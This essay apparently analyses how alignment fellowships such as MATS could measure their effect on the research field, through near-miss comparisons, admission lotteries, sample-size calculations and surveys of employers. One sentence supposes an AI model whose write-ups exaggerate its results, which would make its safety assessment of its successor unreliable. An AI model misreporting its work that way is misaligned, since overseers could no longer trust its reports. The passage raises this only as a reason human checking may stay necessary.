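How much any of this matters to a funder depends on how soon AI matches human researchers, and informed people disagree by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The table shows how many years of independent research a person could do before that point if they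 started training now:

| Training | Match in 2 years | Match in 5 years | Match in 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship | 1.75 | 4.75 | 12.75 |
| Fellowship plus 12-month extension | 0.75 | 3.75 | 11.75 |
| Doctorate (5.5 years) | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The first row is realistic only for someone who could nearly work alone at the start, such as an experienced machine learning researcher changing topic. A beginner who needs two more years of supervision after the fellowship would contribute nothing in the first column. Redirecting experienced people therefore looks far better than training new ones if the forecast is short. If it is long, a slow start matters little, and a doctorate that makes someone a much better researcher could easily be worth the delay.

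The value of starting work sooner also depends on forecasts of AI progress. Six months is a quarter of the time left if AI will match researchers in two years, but only about 4% if it will take 13. MATS's emphasis on speed is therefore reasonable to someone who shares Kidd's expectations, but much less persuasive to someone who shares Erdil's.

The table understates the value of long training because doctoral students and fellows do useful research before they finish, and because people may still need to check automated alignment research after AI can do most of it. If a model's write-ups exaggerate its results, its assessment of whether its successor is safe is also unreliable. But checking automated research requires the judgement of senior researchers, which most new fellows lack, so needing people for longer doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for beginners.

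## How could an alignment program find out whether it works?

Alignment programs reject most of their applicants and usually keep the applications. The 2026 audit, which found that none of 17 programs had published results for a comparison group, proposed a study using those records. A program would use scores from past rounds to find the near-miss applicants, then check public sources to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. If 50% of the applicants who narrowly got in were doing so, compared with 40% of those who narrowly missed, the ten-point gap would be a first estimate of p1 − p0 for borderline applicants.

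### From old scores to a comparison

The program should decide who counts as being in the field before anyone looks up an applicant, and publish that decision with its date. A researcher on a six-month grant, a doctoral student and a fellow at another program could each be counted either way. An analyst who decides such cases after seeing the results can unintentionally shift the gap by several points. The plan should also define how close to the threshold a near miss has to be, because changing that afterwards can easily change the result too.

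An 18-month check is early for a program like MATS, because a fellow who takes the 12-month extension finishes about 15 months after starting and might have barely begun looking for a job. Recording the month in which each person started full-time alignment work, and checking again after three years, would help show whether the program brought new people into the field or sped up the entry of people who would have joined anyway.

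Near misses are harder to identify when mentors make the choice. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Those 63 are the near-miss group, but no single score separates them from the fellows, because each mentor ranked a different set of people. The composite score's cut-off can't be used instead, because mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers who reached them, so clearing the cut-off barely changed anyone's chance of a place. An evaluator would have to use each mentor's list to compare the last person the mentor took with the first one left waiting. MATS should save those lists before any later changes, since Ginther and Heggeness showed how misleading a threshold can be when staff depart from it.

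Applicants gave their details for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. The audit advises programs to get fresh consent or to document a legitimate interest in doing the research, which European law accepts as a ground for using personal data. The analysts should then work with codes instead of names and report nothing about individuals. If programs ask past applicants for consent, rejected applicants who left the field are probably the least likely to reply, and losing them would make the near misses look more successful than they were. A consent checkbox on future application forms avoids this, because applicants tick it before anyone knows how their careers will turn out.

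One person can look up hundreds of careers, as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* showed with 647 profiles. Whoever judges whether a job is alignment research shouldn't know which applicants got in. Since fellows list the program on their profiles, one assistant could copy out each job history, leaving out the program, and another could judge the jobs. The program also needs a rule for how to count people it can't find. If it assumes they left the field, and rejected applicants are harder to find, it will overstate its effect.

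Some near misses get in later, by applying again or because someone declines a place. Dropping them would remove some of the most determined people from the comparison group, and counting them as fellows would be worse. The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group that the first decision put them in, then divide the gap in outcomes by the gap in participation. If 90% of the narrow winners and 30% of the near misses eventually take part, the first decision changed participation by 60 percentage points. A six-point gap in outcomes then implies that taking part has an effect of ten points (6/0.6).

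Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS and join a rival fellowship should also stay in the comparison group, because that is what they do without MATS. The result measures what MATS adds when other fellowships exist. It could be close to zero even if fellowships as a whole do a lot of good, so a funder that supports most of them should be careful about adding up such results.

### Two studies to learn from

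*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Because the funder followed the evaluation scores strictly, the study could compare applicants one or two ranks above the cut-off with those one or two ranks below it, across many competitions. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in further funding, and 28% of them eventually became full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But the winners' publications and citations showed no gain.

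Ranks would also suit MATS, because an evaluator can combine lists from mentors with different standards. The Dutch results depend on which outcome is measured. Grants and professorships suggest that the award made people better scientists, but papers and citations show no sign of it. A fellowship's name on a CV could likewise help someone get an alignment job without making them a better researcher, so an evaluator should look at research output too.

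Part of the Dutch gap arose because losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than winners did (40% compared with 59%). Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because losers had left academia or the country. If rejection discourages people, the harm to rejected applicants shows up in a near-miss study as a benefit to fellows. Suppose 45% of borderline applicants would enter alignment without a program, admission raises this to 50%, and rejection lowers it to 40%. The study would find a ten-point effect when the true gain to fellows is five points, and a program that rejects more borderline applicants than it admits would shrink the field. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near misses how close they came, which costs nothing.

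*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a later study, repeated the comparison for 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Near the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore seems to come from funders choosing stronger applicants. These funders didn't follow the scores strictly, so their near misses are a less reliable comparison group than the Dutch ones. Still, a program that can only compare its fellows with all rejected applicants should expect to exaggerate its effect similarly.

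*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses thresholds to study Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives new companies about $40,000 and shared office space. Judges rank the applicants, and roughly the top 100 in each round get in. Participants can then compete for a place in a smaller scheme with monthly coaching meetings and introductions to useful people.

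In a simple comparison, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterwards. When Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared applicants just above and just below the selection cut-off, they found no detectable effect of the cash and office space. Adding the coaching scheme increased a company's chance of securing finance by 21 percentage points and tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000.

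Neither result is very secure. Only 59 companies got the coaching, and two of the six main findings are no longer even marginally significant without one influential company. The evidence that money alone doesn't help is weaker still. Ranking above the cut-off raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because the program made many exceptions and some companies declined. Detecting an effect diluted that much takes more than 35 times as many applicants as it would with a strict cut-off (1/0.16² is about 39).

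The design is still worth copying because it tests one part of a program separately. MATS could compare fellows who narrowly got its extension with those who narrowly missed it. The Chilean study shows why public sources are better than surveys for this purpose. Only 9% of applicants answered its survey, while 72% of participants answered a separate one.

### How many applicants would it take?

The number of people a study needs in each group is roughly

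n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). Distinguishing 50% from 40% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. The table uses a slightly more careful version of the formula, which gives 388.

| Share in the field (fellows, near misses) | People needed in each group | MATS rounds needed, with 63 near misses in each |
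|---|---|---|
| 45%, 40% | 1,534 | 25 |
| 50%, 40% | 388 | 7 |
| 60%, 40% | 97 | 2 |
| 70%, 40% | 42 | 1 |

These numbers apply to a lottery, or to a simple comparison of fellows with near misses, which leaves some selection effect. Regression discontinuity removes more of that effect but needs many more people, because applicants with high scores are also the ones admitted, and the analysis has to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the fellowship. Schochet (2009), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, estimates that it needs three to four times as many people as an experiment. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives a multiple of 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve around the cut-off and four if they are evenly spread, as ranks are.

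Detecting the ten-point gap with four times the sample of a randomised trial would take about 1,550 people in each group, more than twice the number of fellows MATS has ever had. That figure assumes the analyst can use applicants far from the threshold. Analysts usually discard many of them, and *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* finds that studies then need 9 to 17 times as many people as a randomised trial, which would be 3,500 to 6,600 in each group.

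The study would need fewer people if it had good information about applicants. For example, if earlier publications and jobs explained a quarter of the variation in later careers, it would need about a quarter fewer. But no alignment program is close to having enough fellows, so programs would have to pool their data. They would need to agree on one definition of success, measure each applicant's distance from the threshold in their own round, and identify people who applied to several programs. The result would be an average across programs, which could hide one excellent program among several that do little.

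Until programs pool their data, the simple comparison is more realistic. It will probably overstate the program's effect, because fellows were slightly stronger to begin with and rejection may have discouraged the other applicants. A small gap in a large sample would therefore be good evidence that the effect is small.

A small gap in a small sample is not reliable evidence of whether a program works. Suppose a program compares 60 fellows with 60 near misses and its true effect is ten points. The study has only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so four times out of five it would seem to show that a good program had failed. Any significant estimate would have to be at least about 18 points, nearly twice the true effect.

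The margin of error is therefore more useful than the verdict. If 28 of the 60 fellows and 25 of the 60 near misses are in the field, the gap is five points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +23. At the $50,000 per fellow and 50% displacement assumed earlier, a 23-point effect would cost about $435,000 per added researcher. Before concluding that the program does too little, a funder should decide the smallest effect worth paying for and check that the whole interval falls below it. If that minimum is ten points, this study can't settle the question, because the interval includes effects both above and below ten.

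### Objections, and the case for a lottery

Kidd expects rapid progress in AI, so he is reluctant to wait 6 to 18 months for results or to give mentors slightly weaker fellows for an experiment. This is a reasonable objection to experimenting on future cohorts, but not to studying past ones. Everyone who applied to MATS before mid-2025 got a decision more than 18 months ago, so studying them would take staff time but wouldn't change any admissions.

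A threshold study also leaves out the strongest fellows, who may matter most. Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good expects the best three of 15 participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no near miss is comparable to those three. The audit's author replies that such people would probably have entered the field anyway. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee similarly suspect that coaching helps borderline companies most, because stronger ones need it less and can find it elsewhere more easily. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for alignment fellows.

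Chance events, such as a mentor withdrawing, could provide some evidence. MATS reports that three mentors dropped out before or during the summer 2026 round. When a mentor withdraws after choosing fellows, those applicants may lose their places for reasons unrelated to their ability, and some of them will be outstanding. There would be only a handful of cases a year, but programs could pool them.

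A lottery would give cleaner results than a threshold, but MATS's mentors are volunteers, and Kidd says that MATS can't make them work with people they don't want. However, a mentor who can't choose between two candidates for the last place could let MATS pick one at random, and a mentor with a clear favourite could still take that person. If 40 mentors let MATS pick in each round, it would reach 388 pairs in ten rounds, or sooner if other programs joined.

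Luck already plays a large part in selection near the threshold, because first impressions poorly predict which junior researchers will do well. This weakens the objection, which some people raise, that a lottery is an unfair way to award a place that could shape someone's career. A program could announce the lottery before anyone applies and give the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified. People who know they lost a draw may be less discouraged than people who think a panel rejected them, which would reduce the kind of bias present in the Dutch study.

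J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility* describes a trial design for the Pursuit Fellowship, which trains low-income adults in New York as software engineers. Applicants would consent at the start, and only those who passed the final interview would enter a lottery. Two-thirds of them would get a place, and Pursuit would recruit more applicants to maintain its standards and cohort size. This split gives more applicants a place than an even one would, and it raises the sample needed to detect the ten-point gap only from about 780 people to about 880. Pursuit had not started the trial when J-PAL described it.

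Other selective programs have gone ahead with randomised trials. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a trial of summer programs for high-school students at an elite technical institution. Students who got an offer were more likely to graduate with a science or engineering degree. COOP Careers runs a fellowship that helps underemployed graduates find better jobs. Its *Randomized control trial FAQs* explain the program's lottery to the people involved.

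A precedent closer to alignment is also discouraging. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, ran a tiny admissions lottery in 2012 and planned more. But its *2015 Longitudinal Study* had no control group, which CFAR acknowledged as a concern. A program that wants a useful answer should commit to several lottery rounds at the start.

### Whom would you have hired instead?

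Measuring displacement requires a separate survey of employers. When an organisation hires someone, the evaluator could ask the hiring manager who the other finalists were and whether, if the chosen person had not applied, the manager would have hired someone equally good, hired someone weaker, or left the post open.

The evaluator should ask within a few weeks, before managers forget the other candidates or persuade themselves that their choice was the only possible one. Asking about every recent hire, without mentioning the fellowship, would help keep managers from feeling that they are giving the program a reference. Any ranking the employer made before the offer would be better evidence than memory.

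Suppose the managers of 40 alumni who narrowly got into the program are asked whom they would have hired otherwise. In 18 cases they would have hired someone equally good, in ten someone clearly weaker, and in 12 nobody. The displacement rate d is then 18/40, or 0.45. If the program raises the chance of entering the field by ten percentage points, 100 borderline places would add 100 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5 researchers. A funder who cares only about headcount should also count the ten posts that someone weaker would have filled as displaced, which raises d to 0.7 and lowers the gain to three researchers.

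Some runners-up will have found other alignment jobs, so an evaluator could ask their employers to forward them a short survey a year later. If most of them filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field will have grown more than the first answers suggest.
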